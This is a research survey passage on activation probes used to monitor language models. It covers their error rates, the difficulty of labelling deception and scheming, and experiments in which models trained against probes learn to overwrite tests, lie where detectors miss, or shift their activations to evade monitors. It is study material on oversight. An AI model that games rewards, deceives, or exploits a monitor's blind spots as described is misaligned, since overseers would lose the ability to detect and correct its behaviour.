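The second check makes the alarms far more useful while running on only 1% of the traffic. This assumes that it is no more likely to wrongly flag the probe's false alarms than other harmless responses. But a harmless response that the probe wrongly flags may also look suspicious to a text reader. If the second check wrongly flagged 10% of these responses instead of 1%, the precision in the middle row would fall to 7%. *Activation Monitoring* reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, which is encouraging for designs that combine them.

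A second check that reads only flagged responses cannot catch the bad ones the probe misses. In the middle row, 20 bad responses remain among 989,921 unflagged ones, about 1 in 50,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged responses at random would usually find none of the 20, so the developer would learn little about the probe's recall in use. If the misses had a common cause, such as an unusual language, the system could miss a whole class of misconduct without anyone noticing.

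McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations. For training data, they had GPT-4o write about 8,000 examples and removed those that a simple classifier could label from telltale words. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, mental health discussions and harmful requests. The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The team concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects users.

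The combined system scored every conversation with the probe, sent those with scores nearest the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those conversations. Sending 40% of the conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model worked as well as having it read all of them. Even a 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved the combined result, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. No combination beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but some came close with a fraction of the compute.

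This routing rule suits the study's test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 were bad, the median conversation would be clearly harmless, and a developer would do better to forward the highest-scoring conversations.

Kramár and colleagues sent an input to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when its probe score fell within a range, which they chose by minimising errors on validation data. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash alone. But an attack never reaches Flash if the probe gives it a very low score.

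### Thresholds and calibration

A developer has to fix the alarm threshold before seeing the cases it will apply to, and a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many cases the probe catches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

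These false positive rates apply to single turns. At 1% per turn, about 40% of honest 50-turn runs would contain at least one false alarm if alarms on different turns were independent. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that figure. A developer needs the rate per run to know how many runs someone would have to review.

The threshold should also reflect how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack a weight of 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security a weight of 2. They chose the threshold that minimised the weighted error on short validation prompts and tested it on other kinds of prompt. This is a fairer test than choosing the best threshold for each test set afterwards.

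In an online summary of the high-stakes study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues say their probes were poorly calibrated and consistently underestimated the stakes. They consider this acceptable for a filter but not for decisions that affect users directly.

Even a well-calibrated probe's scores can mislead when the behaviour it detects is rare. Researchers often train and test probes on equal numbers of responses with and without the behaviour. On such data, a calibrated score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a response shows the behaviour. If only 1 response in 10,000 shows it, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. To correct the score, the developer has to know how common the behaviour is, but for hidden misconduct that may be what the developer is trying to find out.

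### New topics, long contexts and many turns

A monitor's error rates also must not rise when the conversations change. The table gives error rates for the cyberattack probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, a plain linear probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

| Error | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
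| Flags harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Flags harmless multi-turn security conversations | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Misses short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses long-context attacks | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Misses multi-turn attacks | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |

The selected probe handled long prompts well, but not attacks that begin innocently and escalate over several turns. It missed about a quarter of these, even though its training data included such conversations. Flash missed half as many. The probe seemed to do better than Flash on harmless multi-turn conversations, but judging by the percentages, the difference was only five conversations out of 61.

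Training on long prompts is an alternative to redesigning the probe. An ordinary attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of the long-context attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much. All the classifiers in the study, including the language models, remained vulnerable to disguised requests.

Kramár and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Google DeepMind used these findings when it added probes against cyber misuse to user-facing versions of Gemini. This is good evidence that probes can be practical at large scale, but the study covers only users' requests and did not test whether a probe can detect misconduct by Gemini itself. Low precision remains a problem even for users' requests. If 1 short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the selected probe's alarms would be real, given its error rates.

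A probe may also rely on words that happened to accompany the target in its training data. The high-stakes probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the team removed the word "emergency". Labelled examples from the new setting can reduce such errors, though a developer may have none for rare misconduct. In the online summary, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 such examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. That was better than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, although the team did not give their language-model monitors the same examples.

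### Whether a probe beats reading the text

A probe is worth using as a monitor if it uses less compute than a text reader or catches cases that the text reader misses. The high-stakes study mainly supports the first reason. Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI tested whether several kinds of probe were more accurate than a simple baseline. For the baseline, they asked GPT-4o whether a passage had some property and measured how strongly its output favored "Yes" over "No".

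Besides a plain linear probe, they tested two other designs. A prompted probe adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and reads the activation at the end of the question. This encourages the model to gather the relevant information in one place, but the model has to process the passage again. The other design uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each activation from a few active features in a large dictionary, here about 64 out of 512,000. The probe takes each feature's highest value over the passage and uses about 1,000 of these values to classify the passage.

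The tests covered harassment, violence, the sentiment of film reviews, and the correctness of GPT-4o's answers to obscure factual questions. Prompted probes generally needed the least training data. With enough data, any of the three probe designs could outperform asking the model, and their advantage was largest on factual correctness. Combining a prompted probe with the model's own answer performed barely better than the better of the two alone.

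The factual test can't separate correctness from difficulty, because Tillman and Mossing kept only questions for which five sampled answers were all correct or all wrong.

They also tested the methods on unfamiliar text, training on English passages and testing on other languages, and training on one conversation format and testing on another. In four comparisons, prompted probes did at least as well as plain ones, while the autoencoder probes did worse in two. This gives developers who must choose one design for varied traffic some reason to prefer a prompted probe, if the extra computation is acceptable.

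The baseline was weaker than a text monitor could be, because GPT-4o had no chance to reason before answering and Tillman and Mossing did little to improve its instructions. They also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on other data, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. They warn that prompted probes have another drawback for detecting misconduct, because a model trained into deceptive habits might treat the monitoring question as a cue to hide its misconduct. A plain probe avoids this risk because it adds no text.

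### Why labels for deception are hard to obtain

Every error rate in a monitoring study depends on the labels. If 1% of the cases labelled harmless were actually harmful, a perfect monitor would appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. GPT-4o supplied the labels in the high-stakes study. People agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time, but with one another only 77.6% of the time. The labels are therefore about as good as human ones, but "high-stakes" is a vague category, and the probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of it.

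The problem is more serious for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the clear examples they would need to test a detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve some result. Labeling a response as strategic deception therefore means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which researchers can rarely verify from the text alone.

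Strategic deception is difficult to distinguish from habit. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, whereas an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be reacting only to the name. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change what the listener knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but added novel-like descriptions of the agent's posture and expression. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A probe trained on such examples might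 learn to detect fiction instead of deception.

A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was not a lie. But after the MASK scenarios, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly. A labelling rule that compares a statement with what the model says elsewhere would count both cases as deception.

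### What lie detectors have learned instead

Researchers can get firmer labels by looking for false statements instead of deceptive intent. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its usual role as a helpful assistant. Under this definition, lines spoken in role-play can be lies. The team accepts this because a false statement may mislead a user whatever the reason for it.

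One study tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on 8,916 responses from three models. The models answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, the true answers came after the assistant's instructions and the false ones came after the character's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. In the second, both answers came after the character's instructions.

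A third test separated truth from obedience to instructions by requiring a certain format, such as square brackets, that only the wrong answer used. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instructions | True answer breaks format |
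|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, including cases where the model is told to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first test alone would have made all five look useful. The format test suggests that the first four had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. In ordinary use, a model that is following instructions is often also being honest, because developers train models to be honest. But a model instructed to lie follows instructions by being dishonest, and a lie detector should catch that case.

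The last row is the team's own probe. The team designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the format test is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence that the change helped. Some confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the team's tests for confounders almost perfectly, but it scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

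More varied training data may solve part of this problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on deceptive text in several styles and reports a mean AUROC of about 0.98 on styles not in the training data. Kumar attributes the earlier failures to narrow data, not to a basic limit of probes. But varying the style does not correct labels that confuse deception with role-play.

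In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) doubt that one probe can cover every kind of deception. Their best universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. They recommend building probes for specific threats. A developer would then have to anticipate each kind of deception and handle more false alarms, since ten probes with a false positive rate of 1% each could together flag up to 10% of harmless responses.

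### From what a model represents to what it does

Even a probe that correctly reads what a model "knows" may not predict what the model will do. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) measured the difference between what a model knows and what it does in a simple game, where gpt-oss-20b had to cross a grid, collect a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal. The researchers collected 3,194 decisions and trained probes to read the model's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open.

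They also fitted a model to the agent's choices to estimate how much the agent valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given the decoded beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the agent made. Suppose a probe puts the agent in cell A with probability 0.8 and in cell B with probability 0.2. If moving right is worth 5 from A and nothing from B, its expected value is 4. If moving up is worth 2 from either cell, an agent that moves up has a gap of 2.

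The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. After reasoning, the moves were more consistent with the decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs were less precise. The probes' accuracy at reading the agent's position in unseen game states fell from 35% to 13%. Part of the improvement in consistency may come from the fitted values, which predicted 45% of the agent's moves after reasoning but only 29% before it, compared with 25% for guessing.

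Three cases are more direct examples that don't depend on those values. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into it. The team also tried to change the model's choice by editing activations from which a separate classifier could predict how decided the model was. Pushing these activations in the direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. When the team instead added a sentence recommending a different move to the model's written reasoning, the choice usually changed. Other edits to the activations might have worked better, so the result does not show that the model ignores the information in them.

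To build a monitor that predicts harmful actions, a developer has to train and test the probe on what agents did. Detecting relevant knowledge is not enough, because an agent could represent a command as harmful equally well whether it runs the command or refuses to.

### Which properties developers can check today

The properties that developers can test most reliably are those for which someone can establish the right label without reading the model's mind.

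| Property | Source of labels | Can developers measure a probe's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, such as violence or a request for a cyberattack | Experts read the text | Yes, for the kinds of text tested |
| Possible harm | People or a language model judge the situation | Yes, but reasonable judges disagree |
| Correctness | An answer key or a program | Yes, with a control for difficulty |
| Contradiction of a known fact | The model's ordinary answer and the true one | Yes, for simple questions |
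| Intent to deceive, or scheming | No agreed source | Not yet |

Scheming, in which a model hides its aims to escape its developers' control, combines the hardest parts of the labelling problem. Researchers can stage it by instructing or training a model to deceive, but Smith and colleagues point out that the resulting behaviour may be obedience or habit rather than scheming. They consider labels from the chain of thought more promising, because a model that writes out a plan to mislead someone leaves little doubt about its intent.

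Those labels count deception as honest behaviour whenever the model does not write it down, which is where a probe would be most valuable. A probe trained on them may therefore learn to detect the written plan, which a text monitor could have found anyway. Until researchers have confirmed cases of unwritten scheming, they cannot measure a probe's recall on it, and a low number of alarms could mean either that such scheming is rare or that the probe misses it.

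## Whether training against a probe makes it unreliable

A probe with low error rates before training can become unreliable in two ways once its score is used to train the model. The model may learn to write bad responses that the probe would have misjudged even before training, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. Or the model's activations may change so that the probe gives the same text a different score, which they call representation evasion and measure as representation drift. A developer can look for semantic evasion by testing the probe on more varied text. Representation evasion is more worrying because it may also mislead other tools that read the same activations.

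### Why a reward sends no gradient through the probe

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward of the policy's rollouts. For one prompt, that average is

J = Σ π(τ) R(τ)

Here τ is a possible rollout, π(τ) is the probability that the policy writes it, R(τ) is its reward, and the sum runs over all possible rollouts. The training program computes each reward after the policy has finished writing and treats it as a fixed number. Only the probabilities then depend on the model's weights, so the gradient with respect to those weights is

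∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇π(τ)

Nobody can add up this sum over every possible text. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π equals π ∇log π, and

∇J = Σ π(τ) R(τ) ∇log π(τ) = E[R ∇log π]

E is an average over rollouts sampled from the policy, which a program can estimate from one batch. The same reasoning applies to GRPO, which uses each rollout's advantage in place of R.

With a probe penalty, the reward becomes R = r − λs, where r is the task reward, s is the probe's score and λ is the penalty's weight. The gradient is then E[(r − λs) ∇log π]. The score only scales the gradient of the tokens' log-probabilities, and the formula doesn't include the derivative of s with respect to the activations.

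A second term appears if the program differentiates through a probe on the policy's own activations:

∇E[s] = E[s ∇log π] + E[∇s]

Fel and colleagues split the gradient into two terms. The term with ∇log π changes which texts the policy writes, while the term with ∇s changes the score of a text already written. For a linear probe, the gradient of the score before the sigmoid with respect to the activation h is the probe's weight vector, w. Training can therefore lower the score by moving h directly against w. Using the probe's score as a reward leaves out the ∇s term. If the probe reads activations from a frozen reference model, that term is exactly zero because the policy's weights don't affect the reference model's activations.

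### Why the derivation does not settle the matter

Training still reinforces any rollout that scores well. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, a response earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests, and a flagged response loses 3.0. If a group of four contains one flagged hack, one missed hack and two failed attempts that compile, the missed hack scores 3.5 and the other three responses score 0.5 each. The missed hack then gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the update favours the kind of hack that the probe misses.

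The activations can also drift, because the activation at each token helps determine the next token. Training may make low-scoring rollouts more likely partly by making the activations that accompany them more common, including on other text. The derivation rules out direct training pressure on the activations, but it does not estimate the size of this indirect effect.

### Penalties on the policy's own activations

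Wong and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained to answer without written reasoning. They built three tasks in which the model learns to hack without any prompting or preparation.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write code that passes the tests | Overwrite the tests |
| Medical chat | Agree with a physician's answer | Agree with the patient's wrong suggestion, for half the reward |
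| Biographies | Write a detailed and accurate paragraph | Invent facts, because detail counts double |

They ran every experiment ten times, each time with a different random seed, which changed the order of the training data. Coding and medical runs lasted 400 steps, and biography runs lasted 200. In the coding task, they counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct responses, or if correct responses fell below half their original rate.

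The main coding probe was an attention probe trained on general examples of deception and sycophancy, with no examples of overwritten tests. On coding responses collected before monitored training, it had an AUROC of 0.84, a recall of 51% and a false positive rate of 10%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, served as a text judge and had a recall of 67% at a false positive rate of 3.5%.

When the penalty from either monitor equaled the reward for a correct solution, models still hacked in most runs. Models trained against the probe ended up slightly worse at coding than before training, and those trained against the judge ended up only slightly better.

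In the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first. The probe missed many hacks even when the team applied it to the original model's activations. Representation drift followed once hacking was common, and lowered the probe's scores by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's threshold was 0.48, so a hack that scored 0.60 on the original model would typically have scored about 0.36 on the trained one and gone undetected. Earlier studies had found such drift when a probe supplied most of the reward or formed part of the loss, but in these runs an ordinary penalty also produced it.

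The drift was mostly near the penalised layer. The team penalised a probe on layer 22 of 36 and checked similar probes on four other layers. They found some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and a slight rise in scores at layers 27 and 35. A probe on a distant layer might therefore have kept working as a held-out check. With text judges, however, the held-out judges also became less accurate. When the team trained against Qwen3-235B, its accuracy fell by 43% on three of the seeds, and the accuracy of three held-out judges fell by 30% to 34%.

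Drift can also occur in a model that never learns to hack. In one run with a low threshold, the probe at first flagged about 60% of responses, none of which were hacks. By the end it flagged almost nothing, and the average drift was −0.2. The penalty had in effect trained away false alarms. That helps the policy learn the task, but a developer monitoring the probe would see the same fall in alarms if the policy had started to conceal something.

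A probe trained on hacks from the coding task itself did much better, with an AUROC of 0.98 and a recall of 92%, and it suppressed hacking. When the team repeated the three runs that had supplied the probe's training data, there was no hacking and no drift. On seven new seeds, hacking stayed suppressed, but the average drift was −0.32. A developer would rarely have such a probe, because building it requires complete training runs in which the model has already learned the hack.

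### Random errors and systematic errors

To separate the effect of a monitor's accuracy from that of its systematic errors, the team simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacks and preserved performance at least as well as the real probe and judge, even when the real monitors were equally or more accurate. A policy can learn which hacks a real monitor tends to miss, but it can't learn to predict random errors.

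The average reward for each strategy partly explains this result. Under a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.80, while an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25. Under the 70% monitor, the hack earns 1.40 and the honest attempt 0.65. Because hacking still earns more under the 70% monitor, that monitor's success relative to the real ones mainly reflects how badly the real ones performed.

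If a is the accuracy of a monitor with random errors and p is the share of honest attempts that succeed, the two strategies pay the same when

a = 1 − p/2

The monitor has to be right 90% of the time to make honesty the better strategy when the solve rate is 20%, but only about 76% of the time when the solve rate is 49%.

Those two figures are the model's starting solve rates on the team's hard and easy sets of coding problems. Without any monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that easy problems delay hacking, by an average of 70 steps across monitored and unmonitored runs (p < 0.001). When the team extended the easy runs to 800 steps, hacking rates changed little.

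### How strong the penalty should be

The team measured a monitor's influence by dividing the average penalty by the average of the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. For example, if a monitor flags 10% of responses and penalizes each by 3.0, the average penalty is 0.3. A policy whose code always compiles and solves 20% of problems gets an average reward of 1.1 before the penalty, so the ratio is about 0.27. The team varied this ratio by changing the threshold, the size of the penalty, and whether the penalty was fixed or proportional to the monitor's score.

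A higher ratio correlated with less hacking (r = −0.65) and more drift (r = −0.24, where more negative values mean more drift). The ratio accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only 6% of the variation in drift. The trade-off seems real, but a developer could not use the ratio to predict how much a given run would damage the probe.

Weak penalties failed even without evasion, because the monitor fired so rarely, or deducted so little reward, that hacking still earned more reward overall when some hacks were caught. With a very strong proportional penalty, up to twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs degenerated and the policy stopped trying to solve the problems. If nearly every response in a group is penalized, a useless one that escapes the penalty gets a high advantage. In the degenerate runs with probes, drift averaged −0.62. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs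 degenerated.

Setting the threshold was also difficult, because false positive rates on the probe's validation data did not always carry over to coding responses. The team chose thresholds that gave rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the validation data. On coding responses, the actual rates were 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%. A developer who expects to penalise 10% of honest responses may therefore penalise about 40% of them.

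### Screening instead of penalising

Screening gives the policy less information about the probe than a penalty does, but in the group of four above, screening would still reinforce the missed hack, with an advantage of +1.41.

In the coding task, screening with a probe eliminated representation drift. Since the screened models trained on the same task for just as long, this is evidence that the penalty caused the drift in penalized models. Some screened runs still ended in hacking, because the probe missed hacks even on the original model's activations. Screening with a text judge had no advantage over a penalty.

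Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen every true hack out of training, but four of ten runs still ended in hacking. Their definition of a hack left out responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, and failed attempts to overwrite the tests. Both kinds stayed in training, and rewarding those that solved the problem also reinforced overwriting the tests. A penalty would have discouraged the full hacks, but screening only withholds their reward, so the filter has to cover related behaviour as well.

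Screening also preserved the probe in *Drop the Act* (2026), which filters training rollouts to reduce reasoning that a model writes after it has already settled on an answer. The original probe separated such reasoning from genuine reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000 before, during and after training. The amount of such reasoning fell even among the longest fifth of responses, so shorter responses do not explain the drop. However, the AUROC could miss damage to the probe, because it would stay at 1.000 if the two groups' scores moved much closer together without overlapping.

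For their two other tasks, Wong and colleagues combined screening with easier problems and a lower threshold. The original medical probe had not reduced hacking. The redesigned version cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. This is surprising for a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 on this task. At its new threshold, the probe caught 75% of hacking responses but also discarded 48% of acceptable ones. That false positive rate would make it useless as a monitor in deployment, but a training run can tolerate losing data.

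In the biography task, the same changes reduced hacking by only 9 points, while a redesigned judge reduced it by 86 points. On responses collected in advance, the probe had a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 32%, but it caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared as hacking became more common. If its false positive rate did not change, the probe was flagging hacks no more often than other responses.

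### Lie detectors in preference training

Probes can also influence preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Avoiding AI Deception* with 65,000 simulated conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. They trained lie detectors on 5% of the pairs and used them to flag lies for simulated human raters. The raters preferred the lie 73% of the time when it was not flagged, and the truthful reply 88% of the time when the lie was flagged.

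They trained Llama 3 models on these preferences using either direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs, or GRPO, which lets the policy generate and compare new responses. The detector's recall had the largest effect. With recall above 80%, the trained models lied less than 25% of the time. With recall of 60% to 70%, GRPO models lied more than 85% of the time. DPO models lied about half as often as GRPO models on average and never more than 65% of the time.

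The raters' preferences alone would not have produced so much lying. If a policy could not tell which lies the detector would miss, truthful responses would win most comparisons once recall passed about 38%. A policy that lies 85% of the time at a recall of 60% to 70% must have learned which lies go unflagged. Cundy and Gleave confirm that when the trained models lied, the detector almost always missed it, so systematic errors caused the harm here, as in the coding task.

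A stronger KL penalty helped keep GRPO models honest. With a detector whose recall was about 68%, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of lies from 95% to as little as 25%. The penalty worked by keeping the model close to an honest starting model, so it would not help a developer whose starting model already deceives. Cundy and Gleave recommend training with a detector only if its recall exceeds 90%.

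### Probes trained against toxicity

Toxic language is easier to study because a text classifier can check the result. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used a probe on the model's activations to pick the least and most toxic replies to each comment, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also used a text classifier to pick the pairs.

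They also fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with a probe's score added to the loss as a penalty, letting gradients flow through the probe. The table shows the share of toxic replies after training (it was 22% to 23% before) and the AUROC of the probes used in training, held-out probes, and new probes fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
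|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, probe in the loss | 35% | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.96–0.97 |

Choosing training pairs with a probe reduced toxicity, and the probe still worked well afterwards. Training on pairs chosen by a text classifier damaged the probes more, even though no probe was used. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when a probe defines which replies are good and which are bad, training favors keeping a feature that separates them.

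The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Each result comes from one run, and toxicity was measured on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies. In the first row, new probes did worse than old ones, which is odd because the new probes were fitted to the model they were tested on. Training with the probe in the loss lowered toxicity by only three points, so the probe's good AUROC was measured on a model whose behaviour had hardly changed.

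### A correctness probe as the whole reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, reports the clearest failure. The students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a puzzle that requires combining a few numbers to reach a target. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be right. Using the probe only to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy by 12 points. The students then continued training the model with the probe's score as the only reward.

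| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 53% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

By the end of the run, most of the policy's answers were wrong, but the probe scored them as almost certainly right. The first 30 steps showed little sign of trouble, so a shorter experiment would have made the reward look safe. A second run with a weaker starting model failed from the beginning.

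The policy received the probe's score only as a reward, so no gradient passed through it, although the report describes the policy as having "gradient access" to the probe. The students read the score from a copy of the policy, which they replaced with the latest version in each round. The failure could therefore have come from the text, from changing activations, or from both. They also found that steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect before this training and raised accuracy by 8 points afterwards, compared with a random direction. The gain was eight answers out of 97, and the effect reversed at a higher steering strength.

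Two milder designs did not collapse. In one, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the result of an exact check, which was 1 for a right answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore could not earn a reward above 0.1, however high its probe score. In the other, they used the probe to choose four of every eight rollouts for training and the exact check to set the reward. Accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training in both cases, but the differences were not statistically significant.

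### Probes in the loss

The derivation suggests that a probe in the loss should fail fastest, and a fixed probe did. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained two models that comply with harmful requests and a third that sometimes lies under pressure. With a fixed probe, the models soon satisfied it but kept much of the harmful behaviour. When the team updated the probe after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially and honesty improved. A KL term kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary requests.

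A new linear probe fitted after this training detected harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one fitted to the original model. This is evidence against Nanda's prediction that repeated retraining will eventually make a model impossible to probe, at least for training runs of this length on models with up to 14 billion parameters. However, the training did not quite produce the behaviour a developer would want, because the models rarely refused harmful requests and often answered as if the user had asked for something harmless.

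Fel and colleagues revisited the same harmfulness setting using a reward from a frozen copy of the model. They report that, at the same level of general ability, the trained model behaved less harmfully and was easier to monitor than with continuously updated probes. In a separate experiment on reward hacking, letting gradients flow through the probe badly damaged it even when the hacking stopped, though a newly fitted linear probe worked. The original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient passed through it. The researchers work at Goodfire, which sells this kind of training.

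That last result seems to conflict with the drift in the coding task. A probe can keep ranking responses correctly after its scores have shifted, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once. The table compares four of them.

| Experiment | Activations the probe reads | KL coefficient | Probe's part in the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
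| Wong and colleagues, coding penalty | The policy's own | 0.001 | A penalty as large as the reward for success | Most runs hacked, with drift |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | A recent copy of the policy | 0.001 | All of it | Accuracy fell from 57% to 32% |
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Fixed labels made before training | 0 to 0.5 | Flags shown to simulated raters | Lies in 7% to 95% of replies |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | The original model's | 0.1 | Choice of all training pairs | Less toxicity, probe intact |

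A frozen copy would have solved only part of the problem in the coding task, because semantic evasion came first and was enough for hacking to become dominant. PROPEL's generator got its reward from a frozen copy and still narrowed its topics to suit the probe.

How easily the policy can succeed honestly seems to matter more. Probes did well in training when honest success was easy, as Nanda's argument about the easiest route predicts. A model can usually reply politely to a rude comment, and in Goodfire's work on hallucinations it could almost always withdraw a doubtful claim. Honest success was harder for Qwen3-4B, which could solve only a fifth of its hard coding problems, and in the preference experiments, where an unflagged lie earned more reward than the truth.

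Both of the clearest failures occurred with a KL coefficient of 0.001, 1/500 of the highest value Cundy and Gleave tried. The coefficients are not strictly comparable, because the algorithms and reward scales differ. Wong and colleagues fixed their coefficient before the monitoring experiments, so nobody knows how much of the hacking and drift a stronger KL penalty would have prevented, or how much it would have reduced coding ability.

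The experiments also differ in how much of the reward depends on the probe. The student project's probe was far more accurate than the one in the coding task, yet it did great damage when it was the only reward. It did none when an exact check limited its influence. High accuracy before training protects a developer only if another part of the reward penalises the answers the probe misjudges.

### What would settle the question

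The most useful experiment would vary these conditions separately on one task. A developer could test all eight combinations of a frozen copy or live activations, a weak or strong KL penalty, and easy or hard problems. Ten runs of each combination would give 40 runs on each side of every comparison, about enough to detect a fall in hacking from 60% to 30%. Each run by Wong and colleagues took 8 to 12 hours on one H200 chip, so all 80 runs would take less than 1,000 chip-hours. Their tasks and code are public.

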